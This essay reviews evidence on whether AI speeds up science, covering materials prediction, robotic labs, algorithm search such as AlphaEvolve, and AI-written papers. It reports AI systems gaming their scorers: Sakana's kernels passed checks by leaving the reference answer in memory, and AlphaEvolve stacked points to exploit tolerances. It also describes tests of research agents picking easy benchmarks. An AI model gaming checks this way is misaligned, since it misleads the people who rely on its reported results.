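A crystal counts as stable in this kind of work if no mixture of other compounds or elements with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of 0 and the compound AB has −1 electronvolt per atom. The four atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could also form one unit of AB plus two atoms of A, with an average energy of −0.5. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.55, the compound is stable by 0.05 electronvolts, or 50 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom. At −0.48, it should eventually break up into AB and A. Chemists call the line of lowest energies the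 convex hull. Each new stable compound lowers the hull for the others, which is why only 380,000 of GNoME's 2.2 million structures stayed on it.

This calculation applies at absolute zero, where heat has no effect, and assumes that each element has its own fixed places in the crystal. Chemists make most of these compounds at many hundreds of degrees, when similar elements tend to share places at random. At 1,000 °C, mixing two elements in equal shares lowers the free energy (which determines what forms when heat matters) by about 76 meV for every atom on the shared places. If keeping the elements apart lowers the energy by less than that, the disordered crystal is more stable, as is nearly always the case for elements as alike as terbium and samarium.

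Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, asked whether GNoME's compounds were novel, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. They are experimental chemists, and they checked entries the way a chemist would:

- On novelty, they picked ten of the 384,870 stable entries at random and found the same basic structure for every one of them in the standard database of known crystals. Typically, GNoME had split one set of places between two similar elements, which made a familiar structure look new.
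- Some entries weren't credible. One predicted fluoride, TbSmF₃₀, contains so much fluorine that parts of it are loose fluorine molecules.
- On usefulness, they counted more than 18,000 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities, and another 23,500 compounds of other highly radioactive elements. Together these make up about 11 percent of the list.

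A sample of ten is too small to rule out tens of thousands of real novelties. If a quarter of the entries were strikingly new, ten random draws would still miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri also accept that a known structure with different elements in it can be a new compound, but they dismissed many of these as trivial because a chemist could have guessed them. Their evidence from the whole list is stronger. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's crystals, which account for 34 percent of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in known crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1 percent of known crystals. GNoME's list would show this pattern if it gave separate positions to similar elements that share positions in real crystals.

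Cheetham and Seshadri thought the underlying method was sound and expected the list to contain some new compounds. Other laboratories had also independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which counts in favour of Merchant and colleagues. These structures are a useful check on the method, like the six of Adam's hypotheses that turned out to have support in older papers. But they are 0.2 percent of the list and probably not typical of it, since chemists tend to make compounds they expect to work.

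### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

On the same day, *Nature* published a second article that seemed to supply the missing experiments. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had attempted 58 predicted compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, describe the process:

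1. The team chose targets that were on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it, according to a public database that they checked against Google DeepMind's, and that shouldn't react with air.
2. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders for each target, and a temperature.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product.
4. An X-ray machine measured the angles at which the product scattered X-rays. Each crystal gives its own pattern of peaks.
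5. Software identified the compounds in the pattern. It then checked them by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of each crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one, and estimates how much of each compound is present.
6. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the failed attempts to choose a better recipe, and the robots tried again.

The last step increased the yield of CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, by about 70 percent. The early recipes formed intermediate compounds that had little energy left to drive the final reaction, and the software found a route through a different intermediate. Over the whole run, 37 percent of 355 recipes produced their target.

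Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised serious problems with the X-ray analysis. He joined a group at Princeton University to check the results one by one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they found at least one of four errors in all but one of the samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. In half of these samples, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to prove anything. In two thirds, the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and the data did not show that order. In eight cases, the A-Lab team had checked the pattern against a different structure from the one predicted. Three compounds were already in the database of known crystals.

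In the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄, for example, if the two metals occupied separate positions, as predicted, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees. That peak is missing, so the metals are mixed, and chemists have studied mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide for years. Five other compounds were variants of Naples yellow, a lead and antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. For some of these, the elements scatter X-rays so similarly that the A-Lab's measurement could hardly have detected an ordered arrangement even if one existed. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

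Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he published more data to show that the samples contained the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without one. His reply is a stronger defence of the experiment than of the word "novel" in the paper's title.

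The correction took more than two years. In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that they had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, a small case of contamination. They also wrote that readers had misinterpreted the claims of novelty, and that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

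This account is too favorable to the original article, which also said that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected version omits that sentence and is retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. It also says that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success. A sample can therefore count because it has the right elements in the right proportions, even if chemists have known the material for decades. This is why the A-Lab team can confirm 36 compounds while Leeman's group finds no new ones. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) supports the critics on this point. It reports that 22 of 35 A-Lab successes have a previously reported disordered relative, and its software found 16 of those 22 relatives without help.

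The A-Lab is still an achievement in automation. It ran about 21 experiments a day and made dozens of compounds for which its software had been given no recipe. But it is weak evidence of faster discovery, because its claimed discoveries did not hold up and the article does not compare it with chemists working on the same targets. The one-sentence summary on a public copy of the corrected article still says that the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds.

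### MatterGen, and what happens when people try to make the predictions

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with requested properties, such as a given hardness, whereas GNoME sorts through candidates. To demonstrate this, the team requested a crystal with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals, and collaborators made one of the suggestions, TaCr₂O₆, which measured 169. Its tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered, and *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that chemists had already made the disordered compound in 1971. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in 2025 that the known compound was also in MatterGen's training data. The measurement still shows that the model can come fairly close to a requested property, but the material used to showcase its ability to design new materials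 was already known.

In *MatterGen* (2023), the model's developers compared it with two older methods, swapping elements in known crystals and searching random structures, on 27 combinations of elements. MatterGen found the highest share of new and stable candidates. An outside comparison by Nathan Szymanski and Christopher Bartel, both of the A-Lab team, had a different result. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025) found that swapping elements produced new stable crystals more often than the generative models it tested. However, the crystals produced by swapping mostly resembled known ones, and the generative models were better at proposing unfamiliar structures.

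All of these comparisons end with a calculation. Di Gianluca's group, at the University of Florida, instead took 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and measured what formed. They counted a result as a success only if the predicted ordered structure appeared and nobody had reported the compound before. Three clearly passed: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Two others nearly passed: a new arrangement of a formula that chemists had listed in 1974, and a new composition in a structure already known for the same three elements. Ten came out disordered, and most of the others broke up into different compounds.

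Nine percent is low, but it may understate how many of the compounds can exist, since the group used only one method of making them. Success rates also depend heavily on which compounds a team chooses to try. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier team that kept to a single well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it tried, and another that tried 15 predicted sulphides and selenides and made none. It is also hard to be sure that a compound is new. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened out known compounds before they started, but when they searched the literature again they found earlier reports of four of their targets.

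The number of predicted materials has grown much faster than the number made. *From prediction to realization*, a recent review, compares millions of predicted stable structures with several hundred that people have made. Language models now propose candidates too. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 test by Discovered Materials, a company that looks for semiconductor materials, seven models each produced between one and four candidates per run that passed the computer checks. Only one candidate, from GPT-5.6 Sol, came with a plausible way to make it. More candidates won't speed up the field if chemists are already short of time to test them.

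### The Toner-Rodgers paper

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper that seemed to show AI overcoming all of these obstacles. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large, unnamed American company with 1,018 scientists who developed new materials. The company had supposedly given its teams an AI tool for generating candidate materials, one group at a time in random order, so the teams still waiting served as a baseline.

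The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to test. According to the paper, 82 percent of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

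Unlike the claims for GNoME and the A-Lab, this was a claim that AI had sped up research. The paper reported a randomised comparison and tracked the effect from discoveries through to products, which the others had not done. The reported gains shrank between discovery and product, as one would expect in practice. Daron Acemoglu, who had just shared the Nobel prize in economics, and David Autor, another prominent MIT economist, praised the paper publicly. Newspapers and other researchers soon cited it as some of the best evidence that AI speeds up science.

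In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who passed them on to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public website that hosted it. It also said the author was no longer at the university. Citing student privacy, MIT didn't publish the review's findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

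Readers of the Toner-Rodgers paper in 2024 had no way to check its numbers. They didn't know which company it described, so they couldn't ask the company, and they couldn't examine the data or try the tool. The A-Lab team had published its X-ray patterns, which let Palgrave find problems within days. Google had kept its TPU designs secret, but people knew that the company used them. The quality of the experiment described in the Toner-Rodgers paper made it easy to forget that nobody outside had seen any of it.

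The A-Lab dispute might also have made readers suspicious of the headline figure. Specialists with the X-ray patterns couldn't agree on whether a few dozen powders were new, and the figure depended on counting new materials across a whole company. The collapse of the paper behind the figure removed a number that many people had relied on and left the size of the effect unknown, but it isn't evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. The better evidence on individual researchers comes from randomised trials in which the investigators collected the data themselves.

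## Programs that search for algorithms, 2022 to 2026

Algorithms are much easier to check than materials. A computer can run a proposed algorithm, see whether the answers are right and measure how long it takes. Between 2022 and 2025, Google DeepMind announced four programs that search for algorithms in this way, and other groups soon built their own. Most of the programs' results are correct. People have argued about whether the results were new, whether a method needing less computation would have found them, and how much difference they make.

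### A proposer, a scorer and a loop

All four programs have the same basic design as the architecture searches. A proposer suggests a candidate, a scorer tests it automatically, and a loop uses the good candidates to guide the next suggestions.

| Program | Proposer | What the scorer measures |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | A neural network that chooses moves in a game | Number of multiplications |
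| AlphaDev (2023) | A neural network that adds one machine instruction at a time | Whether the routine sorts correctly, and how fast |
| FunSearch (2023) | A language model that rewrites one short function | Quality of whatever the function builds |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Two language models that edit up to hundreds of lines | Anything the user can write a test for |

AlphaTensor's game starts from a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents a matrix multiplication. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, each move subtracts a simple pattern from the block, and the game ends when every number is zero. Each pattern stands for one multiplication, so a finished game gives a correct algorithm and the scorer only has to count the moves.

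AlphaDev built sorting routines in a similar way. It cut the routine for three numbers from 18 instructions to 17, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its routines. Within days, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos got GPT-4, a general-purpose chatbot model, to suggest deleting the same instruction. That summer the programmer Cassio Neri published a routine for three numbers that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's.

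In FunSearch, people wrote a program with one function left open, and a language model kept writing new versions of that function. Its best-known result is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496 points.

AlphaEvolve is a more general version of FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe this loop:

1. A person writes the scorer and a starting program, and can add background on the problem.
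2. Software picks one earlier program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. One of two Gemini models, Google's language models, proposes edits to the code.
4. The scorer runs the edited program, on easy tests first and on harder ones if it passes.
5. The program and its scores go into a database, and the loop returns to step 2.

FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Davis (2025), who was sceptical of much else, called this "a remarkable and unexpected improvement".

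People still do a lot of the work in step 1. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of specialists using AlphaEvolve, reports that the specialists put significant effort over many months into finding which constraints and rewards would steer the system to valid solutions. Davis had asked for this information about the published results, along with the number of attempts and the amount of computing they took.

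### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The top right entry of the answer, for example, should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen gets it by adding two products:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

That entry still takes two multiplications. The saving comes from reusing each product in another entry, so seven products are enough for all four entries.

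A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks. Applying Strassen's trick to the blocks, and again inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Larger matrices allow more levels of nesting, so a small saving at 4×4 repeats at every level. The work for an n×n matrix grows as n^2.807 with 49 multiplications per level, and would grow as n^2.792 with 48.

In 2022 AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices to 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The method gives wrong answers for ordinary numbers, for which AlphaTensor did no better than Strassen at this size. AlphaTensor also reduced 5×5 multiplication modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within a week, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, mathematicians in Linz, reduced it to 95. They later developed a search based on random walks, which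 also beat AlphaTensor's result for 5×5 matrices of ordinary numbers.

AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation routine and evolved it into a program that searches for multiplication methods. The version produced after 15 rounds of edits found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. The searches covered 54 matrix sizes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the record for 38 sizes and improved it for 14, which leaves two where it fell short.

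The 48-multiplication method is correct. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the 48 products and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. The scorer also rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number, which ruled out small numerical errors. In early June 2025, Davis objected that the method was nearly useless for ordinary matrices because it relied on complex arithmetic and might need up to 144 real multiplications. Later that month, three French mathematicians replaced its complex coefficients with ordinary fractions. Their later paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), reduced the method's rounding errors.

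AlphaEvolve may not have been first. Novikov and colleagues wrote that it was "the first method to find" a 48-multiplication algorithm for complex matrices, but Kaporin (2024), in *Semi-analytical solution of brent equations*, had announced one the year before, found with a conventional equation solver. He also announced a 32-multiplication method for multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 one, which Novikov and colleagues list among their own improvements. Kaporin's solution was numerical, and the Russian version of his article, *Численно-аналитическое решение уравнений Брента*, refers to a check that is exact only to within rounding error ("up to the floating point tolerance").

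Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) accept Kaporin's method as a valid algorithm in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*. They also prove that the standard transformations can convert AlphaEvolve's method, but not Kaporin's, into an algorithm for real numbers. So Kaporin reached 48 multiplications first, and AlphaEvolve found a different and more useful method.

| Method | Year | Multiplications for 4×4 | Where it works |
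|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 64 | Any numbers |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | Any numbers |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | Ordinary numbers, but not blocks |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| Kaporin | 2024 | 48 | Complex numbers |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues | 2025 | 48 | Ordinary fractions |

The table also includes Abraham Waksman's 1970 method, which needs only 46 multiplications but relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is false when a and b are blocks. The method therefore can't be nested, and Novikov and colleagues exclude such methods in a footnote. Among methods that can be nested, 48 is the record for ordinary and complex numbers. *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's list of open problems, credits AlphaEvolve with reaching 48 first and lists 47 as unsolved.

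The practical gain is small. The accurate version by Dumas and colleagues uses 355 additions and other simple operations, while the form of Strassen's method that needs the fewest, applied twice, uses 165. The new method therefore saves one multiplication but adds 190 simple operations. If the entries are blocks with m rows, multiplying two blocks in the ordinary way takes about 2m³ operations and adding them takes m², so the method reduces the total only when m is above 95, or for matrices with more than about 380 rows. Even for very large matrices, one use of the method saves at most one multiplication in 49, or about 2 percent.

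Theorists mainly want to lower the exponent that describes how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Moran and colleagues give the best bound as 2.371339, but the methods behind that figure are useful only for astronomically large matrices. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the bound with an optimisation program that AlphaEvolve helped design. A few months later, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) cited another paper on the exponent whose title credits "a MacBook and a proof assistant".

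### Twenty dollars of random sampling

Outsiders can't rerun AlphaEvolve because Google DeepMind hasn't released its code, but they have built similar open programs, including ShinkaEvolve, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. These programs have dozens of settings, and their inventors had rarely compared them with simpler methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes that comparison. Risi works at Sakana and Gideoni was an intern there for part of the project, so the comparison did not come from a competitor.

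The first baseline, independent random sampling, gives a language model the same prompt 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. It starts over after ten rounds. Because sequential sampling picks programs regardless of score, it lacks the selection that drives evolution.

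The test consisted of nine mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve had set records. In one, the program has to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts with few hints, and $20 of model fees per problem. The models' training data ended in January 2025, months before Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's answers, so the models are unlikely to have seen those answers in training.

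| Problem (better direction) | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
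| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

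Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six, with two ties in each case. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems. Gideoni and colleagues leave AlphaEvolve out of their ranking because its budget is unknown and probably much larger, and because its users supplied more expert knowledge.

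These results give more support to the claim that the sampling methods are about as good as ShinkaEvolve than to the claim that they are better. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time, and one run can be lucky or unlucky. The average ranks were close, at 1.8 for sequential sampling, 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.3 for independent sampling. But Gideoni and colleagues had tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because it wasn't competitive otherwise.

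The column of earlier records matters most for a discovery claim. Sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve each beat the old record on four problems, and independent sampling did so on two. AlphaEvolve beat the record on all nine, but the problems came from its list of successes. It set a record on about a fifth of the fifty or more problems that Novikov and colleagues tried. The kissing number (how many equal balls can touch a central one) is the clearest case where $20 wasn't enough. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, and none of the $20 runs got past 438.

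Some of the study's most useful experiments concern the work people do before the search starts. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as putting larger circles in the middle. It found its best packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both baselines worse, perhaps because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. When each program has its own prompt, differences in their results can therefore come from the prompts rather than the programs.

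The choice of search space mattered even more. On the uncertainty inequality, every method had improved the record by 0.0002, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could choose about seven numbers instead of three, and all the methods they ran reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This change, made by people, improved the result by about twenty times as much as the searches had under the old formulation.

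The baselines also did well outside mathematics. On ten optimisation contest problems, with 50 programs per method, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a program made for such competitions, on six, but independent sampling beat it on only two.

In the remaining test, the programs designed scaffolds, which are sets of instructions for calling a language model several times to answer one question. The searches picked whichever scaffold scored best over three passes through only 30 problems from a school mathematics contest, and much of the winning score was luck. The chosen scaffolds scored more than ten percentage points lower on the next year's contest, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

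The "random" programs here come from a language model, which has learned from human code and rarely writes nonsense, whereas nearly every random program in the search for optimisers was useless.

Other evidence favors evolution. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, built an open program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of a partly different set of nine problems. With the same language models and budgets, it also beat ShinkaEvolve and another open program, OpenEvolve, on six of the nine. When they removed parts of the program, they found that no single part explained its success, which they credit to the way the parts work together. The head-to-head tests show that some evolutionary programs are better than others, but they didn't include plain sampling.

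Novikov and colleagues have more direct evidence. AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers when they ran it without evolution, giving the model the same starting program every time. A long search on a hard problem may well need selection even if a $20 search doesn't. Gideoni and colleagues expect their own result to hold at larger budgets, and point to a later study in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. Nobody has run the plain baselines with a budget like AlphaEvolve's, because that budget isn't known outside Google.

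### Speedups that came from the scorer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. PyTorch is the software library that most AI researchers use, and engineers had been tuning its standard code for years. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as that code.

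Sakana published the kernels, and within about a day people on the social network X were running them. A user called main_horse timed one with a claimed speedup of 150 times and found that it was about three times slower than the standard code. Other users worked out why the scorer had got it wrong. The scorer ran the standard code first, then the new kernel, and compared the two outputs. The new kernel skipped most of the work, but the memory assigned for its output still held the standard code's answer. The output therefore passed the check, and the scorer recorded an enormous speedup.

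Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had timed its kernels twice and got very different results, which should have prompted someone to check them. Sakana admitted that its system had found a way to cheat, apologised and began correcting its paper. It later released a stricter set of tests. Some of the kernels were still faster than the standard code, but the very large speedups were gone.

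A rough calculation would have given reason for suspicion earlier. Every processor has a maximum number of operations per second. If the standard code for some operation already runs at half that maximum, a kernel that actually does the same arithmetic can be at most twice as fast.

Trying more candidates makes this problem worse. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer. A person who tries 100 candidates has a 1 percent chance of finding one, but a program that tries 10,000 has a 63 percent chance. The flawed candidate will usually have the best score by far, so the program keeps it and builds on it. EURISKO's self-crediting rule became the top-rated rule in the same way.

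AlphaEvolve also exploits flaws in its scorer. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Tao has described asking it for a shape in which certain distances were equal. The scorer accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put several points in almost exactly the same spot. Mathematicians can fix such a scorer by demanding exact answers. A perfect scorer is harder to write for kernels, because their score is a time measured on a real machine.

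### From 23 percent to 1 percent

Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to improve Google's own computing systems. Novikov and colleagues report that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, and that one kernel for running language models became 32 percent faster. They also report that AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit in a future TPU, but that software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently.

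The claim about training Gemini bears most directly on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fast memory, so the code that processes them, called a kernel, has to cut them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix, and AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule for choosing it. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with this rule than with the one Google's engineers had written, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent.

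Both figures can be right, because the kernel is only part of training. If it takes up a share p of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the fraction of the total time saved is

saving = p × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the term in brackets is 0.187. A saving of 0.01 means that p, the kernel's share of training time, was 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5 percent. Doubling the kernel's speed would have saved 2.7 percent of training time, and reducing its running time to zero would have saved little more than 5 percent. AlphaDev's sorting routines had shown the same pattern. They were up to 70 percent faster on very short lists, but only 1.7 percent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

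Speeding up everything else in training by 23 percent as well would cut the total time by 19 percent. Google would need 69 separate savings of 1 percent each to halve the training time.

A 100-day training run now ends one day earlier, but the gain for research is smaller still. If every experiment at the company also ran 1 percent faster, that would be like having 1 percent more experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, progress grows with experiment compute to the power 0.45, so the local gain of 23 percent would speed up research overall by only about 0.45 percent.

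The kernel may also have helped by saving people's time. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve reduced this kind of tuning from months of engineering to days of automated experiments. If such work had taken up 1 percent of the company's research labour, freeing that labour would add another 0.55 percent in the same model. This could matter more as AI takes over more kinds of engineering, but only if the engineers have equally useful work to do next.

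Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a case of an AI system making its successor cheaper to train, and 1 percent of the cost of training Gemini is a lot of money. Davis found the efficiency gains impressive but said there was too little information to judge them properly. Google had no reason to use a slower kernel, so the saving is probably real. But it is measured against the rule the engineers already had, and Novikov and colleagues don't report what those engineers, or 2,000 random samples from Gemini, would have found with the same computing budget.

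## AI-written papers and AI solutions to open problems, 2024 to 2026

AlphaEvolve and similar programs need a person to choose the problem and write the scorer. In August 2024, Sakana AI, which later built ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to work without much of this help. It uses language models to propose research ideas, run experiments, write papers and review them. No automatic test can measure the quality of a research paper, so the system relied on a language model's review.

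### From idea to paper

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) divides the first version's work into idea generation, experiments, analysis and writing. In practice, a run went like this:

1. A person supplied a template, which included a research goal, a working program for a simple experiment and a few sample ideas.
2. A language model proposed more ideas. It searched a database of papers by keyword to decide whether each one was new.
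3. A coding assistant edited the program up to five times and ran it.
4. The language model made charts from the results and wrote the paper.
5. A language model reviewed the paper and recommended accepting or rejecting it.

Sakana said each paper cost about $15 to produce and that the automatic reviewer had "near-human accuracy". Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system on ways to make recommendation software use less energy. They gave it two ideas, and it added ten. It labelled all twelve as new, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on small groups of examples. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper reported success because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although the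 program used more memory.

The automatic reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including several that human reviewers had accepted. The human reviewers had rejected the one paper it accepted.

The test was small, using one dataset and a language model from May 2024. Beel and colleagues were also impressed that each paper cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human work. They estimated that the system was 3 to 11 times as fast as a person writing a paper of similar quality. Since they expected reputable conferences to reject such papers, this estimate isn't evidence of faster research.

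### One acceptance out of three

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which needs no template. The system writes several experimental programs at once and builds a tree of variations on them. It may try to repair programs that crash. A language model compares the results of those that run and picks the most promising ones to develop further. The system first gets a simple program working, then tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts to see which ones matter.

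Sakana's team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One AI paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as arranged. The paper reported that a technique for helping neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways didn't work.

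Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. The system produced about forty ideas, and the team picked three. The team then ran the whole process several times for each idea and picked the best paper. Yamada and colleagues describe this selection openly but don't give the number of runs. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would.

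That test is easy to pass, since workshops typically accept 60 to 80 percent of submissions, according to Yamada and colleagues. At 60 percent, three average submissions would have a 94 percent chance of at least one acceptance, even if nobody picked the best of several runs. The team also found that the accepted paper's training and test data overlapped by about 57 percent, which could make its results unreliable. The flaw was in the code, and neither of the two reviews that the team published mentions it.

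Other AI-written papers have since passed peer review, including one at the main ACL conference on language processing in 2025, with people checking the work along the way. By 2026 the quality had risen. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that nine human reviewers rated 33 papers from Google's ScientistTwo about as highly as accepted human papers. Google ran that evaluation itself, and the problems came with datasets and automatic scores. In another 2026 study, an agent using one of the same language models as ScientistTwo wrote two papers on more open-ended problems, and experts rejected both.

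### Testing for four kinds of bad practice

A paper can look sound even if its experiments were not. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested the second AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, for four kinds of bad practice, with a separate experiment for each. They invented a task to avoid contamination. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determined whether the row was correct.

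To test for poor choice of benchmarks, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled them and asked each system to pick four. The AI Scientist chose about equally from all levels of difficulty when it wasn't shown earlier methods' scores. When it was shown them, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18 to 47 percent. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list about 80 percent of the time.

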